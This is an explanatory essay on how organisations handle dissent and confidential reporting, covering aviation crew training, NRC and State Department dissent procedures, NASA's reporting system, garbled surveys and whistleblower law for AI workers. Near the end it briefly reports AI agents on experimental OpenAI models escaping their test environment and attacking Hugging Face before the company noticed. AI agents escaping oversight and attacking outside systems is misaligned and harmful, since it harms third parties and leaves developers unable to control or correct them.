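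Airline pilots still sometimes hesitate to speak up about safety despite years of CRM training. *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (Perkins et al., 2022) reports a survey of 822 airline pilots, two-thirds of whom said that as first officers they had hesitated to raise a safety concern between one and ten times a year. Many pilots fly hundreds of flights a year, so they may have hesitated on only a few per cent of flights, and some may have eventually spoken up. First officers complained of captains who micromanaged or demeaned them, and found it easier to speak up when captains asked for criticism and admitted that they could be wrong. Without similar surveys from before CRM, nobody can say whether first officers used to hesitate more.

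### Effects on accidents

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but it is very hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to CRM. Airlines gained better engines, simulators and warning systems over the same decades, and the training spread so widely that few airlines without it remain for comparison. *Speaking Up?* repeats a popular account in which CRM brought South Korea's crash rate into line with that of less hierarchical countries. The account doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effects of other changes there, and it fits poorly with Noort and colleagues' finding that crews' behaviour changed mainly where power distance was low.

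There is better evidence that pilots have continued to fail to monitor or challenge each other. The safety board reviewed 37 major accidents of U.S. airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew played a part, and found such failures in three-quarters of them. Researchers in the 1990s also noticed that accidents tended to happen with the captain flying and the first officer monitoring, an arrangement that makes the junior pilot responsible for correcting the senior one.

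Becker (2024), in *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, studied serious events in commercial aviation from 2000 to 2020 and found the same pattern, despite crew resource management training. Becker judged that the pilots could have prevented nearly all of the events. Captains may take the controls when conditions are bad, which would produce some of the pattern even if first officers always spoke up. Becker classes most of the events as happening in normal operation, but that only means the aircraft was airworthy and there was no emergency, so there could still have been a storm.

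In Becker's surveys, pilots in general, not only first officers, were reluctant to make "hard interventions" such as taking control. A graded challenge depends on this last of its four steps, because a captain who is sure that his first officer will never take the controls can ignore the other three.

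## Formal dissent on the record

Some US government agencies allow *formal dissent*, in which an employee puts a disagreement in writing under her own name and someone senior must answer it with reasons. If the answer is no, she carries out the decision anyway. Agencies use this process because many disputes at work involve questions that take months to examine, and because few employees can intervene directly, as a first officer can by taking the controls as a last resort when he can't persuade the captain.

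If the laboratory technician had such a procedure, she could file a signed objection to the 48-hour limit and keep discarding samples that exceed it. Her manager would have to change the rule or explain it to her, and the laboratory's records would stay accurate. But patients would still have to give blood twice until the review ended.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has two procedures of this kind, one for drafts and one for settled positions. An NRC history dates the second to about 1976 and suggests the agency created it because people were raising technical concerns in public.

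### Objecting to a draft

NRC staff sign a document as it moves toward approval. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, gives the example of an inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed the draft, three of them twice, and the report lists each approval with its date.

If one of those ten had disagreed and her colleagues had failed to satisfy her, she could have used the *non-concurrence process*. The list would then have shown her name with a non-concurrence instead of an approval. She would also have explained her objection on a form, and the agency would have had to answer it in writing.

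The process is open only to people who work on the document, and it doesn't give them a veto. In 2018 the manager responsible for signing a document could issue it before the evaluation of the objection was finished, if there was a "compelling reason". An employee who still disagrees after the document is issued can start again under the second procedure.

### Objecting to a settled position

A *differing professional opinion* challenges a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Any employee can file one, with a few exceptions such as the commissioners themselves, and so can contractors. In its directive on the programme, the NRC (2023) sets out these steps, with a target time for most of them:

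1. The employee first discusses the matter informally, normally with her supervisor or with the managers responsible for the position.
2. If that fails, she files a form. It asks what the agency's position is, why she disagrees, what she would do instead, and what will happen if the agency ignores her. She can also name people she would like on the review panel.
3. A programme manager checks within 10 business days that the submission qualifies. A repeat of an old issue doesn't, unless there is significant new information.
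4. The programme manager may spend another 10 days trying to broker an agreement between her and the decision-maker.
5. If they can't agree, the agency appoints a panel within 10 days. It normally has three members, one of them from her list.
6. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, investigates, and reports within 75 days.
7. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within 30 days and sends her the reasons.

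An employee who loses has 15 days to appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official, the executive director for operations. Contractors cannot appeal.

The rules protect the panel's independence fairly well. No member should have authority over the employee, and as far as possible none should have helped form the position she is challenging. The panel may not consider her qualifications or her possible motives. However, its report is only advice, and the person who decides runs the office whose work is in dispute. The first separate decision-maker is therefore the one who hears the appeal.

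The target times add up to 135 business days, or about six months. An appeal can take another 15 business days to file and 77 to decide, for a total of 227, or more than ten months. That may be reasonable for a dispute about how to calculate the strength of a reactor part, but it would be too slow for a leaking pipe. The programme manager is therefore supposed to alert senior officials at once if a submission seems to involve an immediate danger to the public.

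Whatever the outcome, the employee must do the tasks the final decision assigns her, "even if they do not agree". This is the main difference from stop-work authority, under which work stops until somebody settles the dispute. The agency can let people object at length because their objections don't delay its work, and the employee gets a hearing without having to refuse an order.

### How often staff dissent

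In a late 2014 post, the NRC reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. One was withdrawn by its author and 24 had led to decisions, so three were apparently still open. Four years later, Lochbaum put the number at fewer than a dozen a year.

The NRC had roughly 3,700 employees in this period, so 28 filings in about ten years is one for every 1,300 employee-years. Staff at the Virginia Mason hospital each raised a safety alert about once every six months. The comparison is unfair in one way, since a hospital alert can concern something as minor as an outdated sandwich, while the NRC procedure requires a form, a panel and half a year. Employees will not use it for small doubts, and the NRC relies on ordinary conversation for those.

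It is unclear whether more people would have filed if they had felt safe, because two accounts of the programme contradict each other. The NRC's post said that only 15% of employees would be *unwilling* to use it. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that monitors the nuclear industry, says that only 15% would be *willing*.

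The agency is right. The 2015 survey asked staff whether they would be willing to use the programme in appropriate circumstances, and 62% said yes. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) reports that this was seven points lower than in 2012, so the 2012 figure was 69%. Lochbaum, who worked for the campaign group, had himself reported in 2015 that 69% were willing and 15% were not. The group's later page evidently reversed the figure.

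The correct figure is less alarming, but other answers in the survey are not reassuring. The 2015 report gives each result and its change since the two earlier surveys, so the earlier figures in this table come from subtracting those changes and could be off by a point.

| Share of staff who agreed about the programme | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would be willing to use it | 70% | 69% | 62% |
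| Senior management supports it | 62% | 59% | 49% |
| It is effective | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| It functions properly | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| It has no negative effect on careers | 37% | 36% | 31% |

Many of the others were unsure. In the figures the agency quoted in 2014, 18% thought that using the programme could affect a career and 46% didn't know. This uncertainty is unsurprising, since so few employees have ever met anyone who has used it. Still, about twice as many people said they would use the programme as believed it was safe for their careers, so some of them were presumably prepared to take a risk, or overstated their willingness in the questionnaire.

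In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013), which 2,981 of 3,755 employees answered, questions about the agency's two dissent procedures got the lowest score of 20 topics. Senior managers, who are the least likely to need the procedures, gave favourable answers 86% of the time, compared with 55% for staff who supervised nobody.

Lochbaum compared the NRC's figures with those from Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant that the agency kept shut until 2004, partly because of its poor safety culture. At the plant, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the agency's formal dissent programme. But filing a formal opinion against one's own agency is a much bigger step than raising a concern with a manager, so the similar figures don't show that the NRC's safety culture was as poor as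 the plant's. The plant's figure is more comparable to the 68% of NRC employees who said in 2015 that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

### What happened to the people who objected

The NRC also surveyed people who had used the procedures. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three-quarters of those surveyed about non-concurrence reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought the agency had passed them over for promotion.

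Those percentages could come from as few as eight people, since six, five and two out of eight round to these figures. The true number may well be larger. But even a few poor reviews can deter a whole office if people hear about them, and in 2015 one employee in five had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view.

People who filed differing professional opinions gave a much more positive account at about the same time. The agency approached the 12 who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. Six had received an award. The survey missed anyone who had resigned in disgust, and the post doesn't give the number of the 24 decisions that favored the employee.

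A later survey seemed to show the opposite. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for years, wrote an internal study of reprisal that the NRC circulated in January 2018. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that every user of the differing-opinion programme who answered the survey in 2016 felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement.

"Every user" may refer to just one person. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, obtained a leaked copy of a page that the agency had blacked out. Each answer from 2016 was either 0% or 100%, as it would be if only one person had replied. Lochbaum acknowledged this, but said that more than one person who had filed an opinion had told him privately that they reported negative consequences in the survey. Pedersen's own inquiries suggested five reports of reprisal across the agency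 in three years.

Neither survey can show how common retaliation was. An employee who gets a poor review after dissenting may have been punished for it, or may have got the same review anyway, and a few questionnaires can't establish which. Colleagues can't tell either, so they may keep quiet in both cases.

### The 2018 overhaul

Later in 2018 the NRC reviewed both procedures. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) drew on an assessment from the same year that combined staff surveys with long written comments from people who had taken part in cases. With additional material from interviews, the project collected over 400 complaints and 200 suggestions.

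Employees who had objected mostly complained that the procedures didn't work well enough, for example because reviewers lacked independence. The managers who decided the cases mostly complained about how much staff time the cases took. Harrison called this the project's biggest challenge, since the agency had to improve the reviews while using fewer resources. The agency's tracking data confirmed that cases took too long but could not confirm or refute the other complaints.

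Harrison recommended keeping the procedures as easy to enter as before but varying the effort spent on each case. A new and serious issue would still get a full panel, while a manager could quickly dispose of a repeated one. The 2023 directive adopted much of this, including the attempt to broker an agreement and the option of a smaller panel. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports nuclear power, asks for further changes of this kind in its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), with faster answers and a response in proportion to the safety stakes.

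Scaling the review to an objection's importance is risky because somebody has to judge that importance before anyone has examined the objection. Virginia Mason had this problem when it accepted only "significant" alerts. The NRC's approach is safer because it accepts objections before sorting them, but an employee whose case gets one reviewer instead of three may reasonably suspect that the agency has already decided.

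### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a similar procedure since 1971, when Secretary of State William Rogers created the *Dissent Channel* to carry their doubts about policy to the top of the State Department. During the Vietnam War, many of them believed that the department ignored or suppressed those doubts.

The department's Foreign Affairs Manual limits the channel to substantive questions of foreign policy and forbids reprisals. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary, must acknowledge a message within two working days and normally gives a full reply within 30 to 60. A diplomat gets an answer much sooner than an NRC engineer does, but no independent panel investigates the claim.

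The channel could guarantee little to those who used it. In an early case, in April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded his staff's protest at American silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The policy did not change, and the Nixon administration soon removed Blood from his post.

Most dissent messages have come from one person or a small group, but in January 2017 about 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's order barring travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Drafts passed from embassy to embassy, and the press had the text before the department formally received it. The White House press secretary said that officials who objected should "get with the program" or leave.

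Signing the dissent did not excuse anyone from following the order. A consular officer who thought the ban was wrong still had to refuse visas to the people it covered, resign, or openly disobey. The Japanese diplomat Sugihara faced a similar choice and secretly issued the visas. Formal dissent helps least in such cases, because the harm happens while the dissenters wait for a reply.

Leaks have changed the channel's purpose. When diplomats privately ask the secretary to reconsider a policy, the secretary can do so without losing face. Once their message is in a newspaper, changing the policy looks like giving in to the staff, and the signatories look like political opponents. A leak also gives managers a good reason to limit who sees the next message. But diplomats whose private messages never change anything may conclude that publicity is their only way to apply pressure.

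The State Department has kept dissent messages from Congress by arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent. In July 2021, 23 members of the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could fall quickly once American troops left, which it did the following month. Secretary of State Antony Blinken used this argument to resist giving the message to a House committee. In 2023, under threat of a contempt vote, he let the committee's members read a version without the signers' names.

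The NRC takes nearly the opposite view of publicity. It publishes summaries of its decisions on differing opinions and releases key records if the employee asks. According to Harrison, staff surveys at the US Food and Drug Administration improved after it made differing opinions more visible. These agencies publish after the case has closed, and the NRC gives the employee a say, so publication probably damages trust much less than a leak in the middle of an argument would.

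Diplomats' jobs have become less secure since then. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that made failing to faithfully implement the president's foreign policy grounds for discipline, including dismissal. In July the department laid off more than 1,300 people, 246 of them from the Foreign Service. Many of the department's staff are civil servants, and a government-wide rule from February 2026 allows agencies to move civil servants in policy jobs into a category with much weaker protection against dismissal.

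On paper, a diplomat who dissents and then complies breaks none of these rules. The 2025 order targets people who fail to carry out a policy, which would include those who silently deviate from it. But the department can see from a signed message who disagrees, and the promise of no reprisals offers less protection to someone who can be dismissed for other reasons. A diplomat with doubts now has more reason to keep them private, whether or not she intends to comply.

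### Dissent at NASA

NASA strengthened its dissent procedure after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers had worried about damage from a piece of foam but failed to get the images they wanted. The agency's rules now describe three positions a team member can take on a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and ask for a formal dissent.

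The second option is useful because it separates doubts that a person only wants colleagues to know about from an objection that needs a ruling. If someone chooses the third option, she and the people she disagrees with write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The dispute then goes to the next level of management, and can reach the head of the agency.

At NASA, a formal dissent travels up two lines of authority at once. NASA separates the managers responsible for a programme's cost and schedule from the engineers responsible for its technical standards, as Harrison noted when comparing it with the NRC. An engineer's dissent therefore reaches someone whose budget doesn't depend on how it is resolved. At the NRC, an employee may have to wait until the appeal to reach such a person.

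The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule strained this system. In June 2024, several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. NASA and Boeing argued for weeks about whether it could safely bring them home. NASA sent it back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

The investigators' report, which NASA released in February 2026, criticised how people had handled disagreement. Staff described shouting in meetings and said that managers dismissed views that didn't fit the outcome they wanted. The more cautious side still won the main argument, which shows that a good decision doesn't prove people felt free to object. A written procedure also starts too late to help an engineer who has already been shouted down and decided to drop the matter.

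### When a dissent changes nothing

Most formal dissents probably don't change the decision. That alone doesn't mean the procedure has failed, because some dissenters are wrong and people settle the easier disagreements before anyone fills in a form. The invented figures below show how misleading it can be to judge a procedure by how often dissent changes a decision. In these figures, an agency never changes a decision that was right.

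| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents filed | 40 | 40 |
| Dissents that were correct | 4 | 20 |
| Decisions changed | 3 | 10 |
| Share of all dissents that changed a decision | 7.5% | 25% |
| Share of correct dissents that changed a decision | 75% | 50% |

Agency B has left ten bad decisions standing and Agency A only one, even though B looks more open to persuasion. Suppose another 12 people at Agency A had correct objections but never filed them. Then A has corrected only 3 of 16 bad decisions, or 19%, despite its excellent procedure.

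Harrison wrote in his report that the NRC must avoid both losing a sound objection because an employee stays silent and hearing one but failing to act on it. He rejected the number of filings as a measure of success because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, much like the number of cord pulls in a car plant. He suggested judging each case by whether the participants had lived up to the agency's values. That test would reveal rudeness but could miss an engineering error made by a courteous panel.

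The managers and staff he interviewed largely agreed that the NRC should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because employees deserve a formal answer. This argument has some merit. A technician who learns that one substance in the blood breaks down after two days may stop objecting and follow the rule more willingly. But this depends on how good the reasons are. In focus groups before the 2015 survey, NRC staff said that non-concurrence existed to document disagreement and had no influence on decisions, and an employee who believes that will not bother to use it.

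A better test would use the records themselves. On the NRC's form, dissenters describe what will happen if the agency rejects their objection, so each rejected dissent contains a prediction. Five years later, somebody outside the original dispute could check which predictions came true. The Kabul message's prediction came true within weeks. If an agency's rejected dissenters usually turn out to be wrong, the agency can show its staff evidence that it was right to overrule them.

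## Confidential reporting and protection from reprisal

Employees who formally dissent must sign their objections, and some staff at the nuclear regulator reported receiving poor performance reviews after doing so. Other systems protect employees by hiding their names, limiting what action others can take against them, or both.

The recipients of an *anonymous* report cannot identify its author. A trusted third party knows who wrote a *confidential* report and keeps her name from the people who could punish her. *Immunity* is a promise not to punish some or all of what a report reveals, even if everybody learns who wrote it.

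Suppose the laboratory technician has been testing samples older than 48 hours and recording them as 47 hours old. If she leaves an unsigned note saying the limit is too strict, her manager can't ask which tests she means, and with only three technicians he may guess who wrote it anyway. If she tells an outside body in confidence, it can ring her with questions and pass on the answers without her name, but she has to trust it. If the manager promises not to dismiss anyone who owns up to a false entry, she can explain everything in person, though he can't promise that her colleagues will forgive her.

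### How NASA collects reports from pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System combines all these protections. Before a TWA airliner crashed in 1974, United Airlines had reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, said it didn't know what to do with the information. The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more to an agency that doesn't police them.

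The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anybody else fills in a form on paper or online. One strip of the form holds her name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, they send it to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.
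3. If any other report is urgent, they remove the names and alert the FAA and others promptly.
4. They may contact the author if something is unclear.
5. They stamp the strip with the time, return it to her as a receipt and keep no copy.
6. They delete everything else that could identify her or anybody she mentions.

In its similar reporting system for railways, NASA also removes company names and deletes dates and times or makes them less specific. Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the reporter, it can no longer look up who wrote the report. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the aviation system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

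The strip is also the author's proof if she needs immunity. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. She reports it to NASA, but a controller has seen the mistake too and tells the FAA. The FAA can investigate using the controller's information and may formally find that she broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
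- The case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

Silent deviation is deliberate, so it fails the first condition for avoiding a penalty. A pilot who skips a checklist item she considers pointless can still report it to NASA, and the FAA won't use that report against her unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But if the FAA finds out some other way, it can penalize her even though she reported it. This limit is reasonable, because otherwise pilots could break any rule they disliked and avoid the penalty by filing a report. But people who deviate on purpose may know more about which rules don't work, and they have less reason to report than people who make mistakes.

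NASA's confidential reporting system does little for people who think reporting is futile. NASA publishes its findings, but people who file reports get only a receipt, with no individual answer about what changed.

### Why the reports are not accident rates

AOPA puts the number of reports in 2017 at 94,302, or more than 1,800 a week. From the system's start to September 2017, NASA received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, about one for every 234 reports.

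These numbers don't measure how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary and some people have more to gain from it. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots fly at the wrong altitude 1,000 times a year and fly while badly tired 1,000 times a year. A controller may well notice a wrong altitude, so pilots report 600 of those cases to get the waiver. Nobody else notices the tiredness, and pilots report only 50 of those cases. Wrong altitudes would then look twelve times as common as tiredness in the database.

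Organisations may send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, so the count can also rise when another airline begins to do this, even if flying is no more dangerous than before.

The reports are much better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often. AOPA credits them with the sterile cockpit rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. To write such a rule, regulators need clear accounts of distracted crews but not an exact count of them.

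### A survey that protects people who say yes

A confidential survey still leaves a record of who complained, and a worker may fear that somebody will leak it. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a way to make such a record much less revealing. They telephoned workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, a website on development economics, they asked 2,245 workers whether their direct supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually.

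The researchers randomly assigned some workers to plain questions and others to *hard garbling*, in which the system automatically records a random share of "no" answers as "yes" but never changes a "yes" to a "no". A worker whose record shows a complaint can therefore truthfully say that the system may have put it there. In slides also called *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Heath (2024), one of the researchers, traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Warner.

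In the table, the last column applies the researchers' percentage increases to the rates under plain questions.

| Type of harassment | Workers who reported it when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

The percentage increases differ widely, but each amounts to between four and five percentage points, or about one more worker in 22 reporting harassment when she had deniability. Random assignment makes it likely that the method caused the rise, but doesn't show that every extra report was true. Garbling also protects a worker who falsely accuses a supervisor out of spite, although one false "yes" can do the supervisor little harm.

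The researchers also tried building rapport with workers before asking the sensitive questions, and removing the record of which team each worker belonged to. In an earlier version of the paper, Boudreau and colleagues report that neither change significantly raised reporting overall, and that removing the team records made it impossible to compare teams. With those records, they found that harassment was not confined to a few managers and that victims were often the only ones in their team to be harassed.

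### The arithmetic of garbling

Suppose an employer asks 1,000 people whether they have a complaint, and 10% do. If all of them answer truthfully and the system flips 20% of the "no" answers, the employer sees this:

| True answer | People | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| No | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 720 |

The record shows complaints from 28% of them. If *t* is the true rate and *g* is the share of "no" answers that the system flips, the recorded rate is

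*r* = *t* + (1 − *t*)*g*

The employer knows *g* because it chose it, so it can solve for the true rate:

*t* = (*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*) = (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 10%

Only 100 of the 280 recorded complaints (36%) are real. An employer therefore can't fairly discipline a supervisor because of one "yes", or even be sure that the worker who gave it has a complaint. A worker who needs help today has to use another channel.

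Garbling also makes the estimate less precise. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for a survey of 1,000 people, assuming the system flips each "no" independently.

| "No" answers flipped | Recorded "yes" rate | Recorded "yes" answers that are real | Margin of error in the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | ±1.9 points |
| 5% | 14.5% | 69% | ±2.3 points |
| 20% | 28% | 36% | ±3.5 points |
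| 50% | 55% | 18% | ±6.2 points |

With a 20% flip rate, an employer loses fairly little precision when it combines answers across a large workforce, but it can't tell much about any single small team. In a team of ten with no complaints, there is about a one in three chance that the record shows three or more.

The protection is also incomplete. Before the survey, a supervisor would have estimated a 10% chance that a given worker had a complaint. Once he sees her recorded "yes", the chance rises to 36%, and a vindictive supervisor may consider that enough reason to retaliate.

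The same method could estimate how many workers silently deviate from a rule, which an employer can't learn from records those workers have falsified. A company with thousands of raters is large enough to use it, though a laboratory with three technicians is far too small. The resulting percentage wouldn't show why workers deviate, so the company would still need somebody to explain what is wrong with the rule.

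### What the law gives people who work on AI

Lawmakers have recently extended whistleblower protection to some people who build AI systems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, applies across many industries. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive for AI workers, it has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

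| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| People with protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, the self-employed, and people who work under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers |
| What they can report | A serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields |
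| Internal channel | Anonymous, at developers with revenue above $500 million | Confidential, generally at firms with 50 or more workers |
| Reply to the author | An update every month | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months |

SB 53 protects *covered employees*, who are responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a loss of control over a model, if either injures somebody. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the definition of a covered employee could include a large share of a company's staff, such as everybody responsible for information security, or only a few members of its safety team. A court may have to decide. An engineer who is unsure whether she is covered therefore has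 to choose whether to report without knowing if the law protects her.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53, to the authorities, even if they fall outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee. But only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

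A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over her or the problem. If she uses the anonymous internal route, the company must tell her each month how its investigation is going and what it has done. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she accuses. The company's duty to reply is more definite than NASA's, and these rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report.

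The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous route if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protects her from reprisal only if she also had *reasonable cause* for the belief. If her identity becomes known and a court finds that she was sincere but had too little evidence, she may have no claim under this law.

The laws also differ on who must prove why an employer punished someone. In California, the employee must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Under the EU Directive, an employee need only show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer justifies its action.

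California's fines for retaliation are small. The Institute for Law & AI puts them at up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer's breach of SB 53's other duties. An employee who sues for damages could cost the company much more.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a provider of such models. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions, which is usually not possible with an unsigned note. The Commission has a separate complaints tool that doesn't require a professional connection, but its users must give their names.

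AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three designated staff receive all reports and that the Office has committed to replying within three months, or six at most. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, thinks the safeguards are good as written but says it cannot verify them in practice. It also advised the AI Office on the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge.

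### Contracted raters and labellers

California's law largely leaves out contracted raters. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among those amendments. The Institute for Law & AI says the state's general whistleblower law doesn't cover contractors either, although someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. A rater on a vendor's payroll is the vendor's employee, so the general law may protect her from reprisal by the vendor if she reports a crime, but it gives her no right to use the AI company's anonymous reporting channel.

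The EU Directive covers far more raters, including those who are self-employed or work for subcontractors. It forbids reprisals such as refusing to renew a temporary contract, ending a contract for services early, and blacklisting, which are the most likely ways for a company to get rid of a rater. But although a firm must open its internal reporting channel to its own workers, it can choose whether to admit contractors. A rater may therefore have to report to her vendor, which wants to keep the firm as a customer, or go straight to the authorities.

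Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects a rater only if EU law governs her working relationship. A rater in Nairobi on a Kenyan contract could report through the AI Office's tool, but the Directive would not help her if her vendor found out and dropped her. Protection may also vary within the EU, because the Commission found in 2024 that several countries had transposed the Directive poorly.

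An even larger gap is that these laws protect only reports of illegality or grave danger, and most objections to an instruction involve neither. A rater who finds strangers' medical records in her task may have discovered a breach of data protection law, but if she objects that the rule about medicine doses makes the model less useful, she has no legal breach to report, even if she is right.

### Use and enforcement in 2026

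It is too early to say whether employees use these routes. California's Attorney General must publish yearly figures on reports from covered employees, but only from January 2027. In Europe, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used the Office's whistleblower tool.

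The best-known allegations of 2026 reached the public by other routes. In September, the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it only learned that it had lost control of the agents when Hugging Face told it days later.

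California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. Its first page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, but not the whistleblower sections of SB 53.

A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows why the burden of proof matters. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53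 might not have helped her anyway, since a concern about child safety would probably fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to pass a stronger federal law, but the proposals were still pending in August.

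## Raters and labellers who disagree with their instructions

Whistleblower laws rarely help a rater who thinks a guideline is wrong but not illegal. She has to rely on the reporting channels that her rating tool and vendor provide. Most of these are for reporting faults in a single item, such as a question with no correct answer, so it is much harder for her to report that the rule for judging answers is bad.

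### How much rating people still do

AI models now do a lot of labelling, and nobody seems to have published how many people still do it in 2026. CWA, a US communications workers' union, refers only to "tens of thousands" of data workers in the United States and elsewhere.

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned firm, employs staff to rate answers for Google. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a 2025 Guardian article for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten of the firm's current and former workers. According to these workers, GlobalLogic began in 2023 with 25 "super raters", who often had specialist knowledge, and expanded to almost 2,000. Layoffs had reduced the total, including generalist raters, to about 1,500 by September 2025. The raters compare pairs of answers, check facts, rewrite text and moderate offensive output. Google says that it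 uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work and that they do not directly affect its models.

Researchers still hire people to check data. For *Multi-SFT* (2026), annotators graded material for training models to follow instructions in several languages. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) had five people label every sample. But employers increasingly ask whether they need people at all. Two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed said AI annotators made fewer errors than people, though the errors were harder to explain. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* mentions internal documents about using data from GlobalLogic's human raters to automate its rating. An automated rater trained on people's labels could repeat their silent deviations on far more items than they saw.

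### What each outlet can express

Rating projects offer different combinations of these outlets, and some offer almost none.

| Outlet | What a rater can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Skip or "unsure" | She can't judge this item | The reason |
| Flag | Something is wrong with this item | Usually, an objection to a rule |
| Comment | Anything, in her own words | Any guarantee that somebody will read it |
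| Clarification log | She doesn't know what a rule means | Disagreement with a rule she understands |
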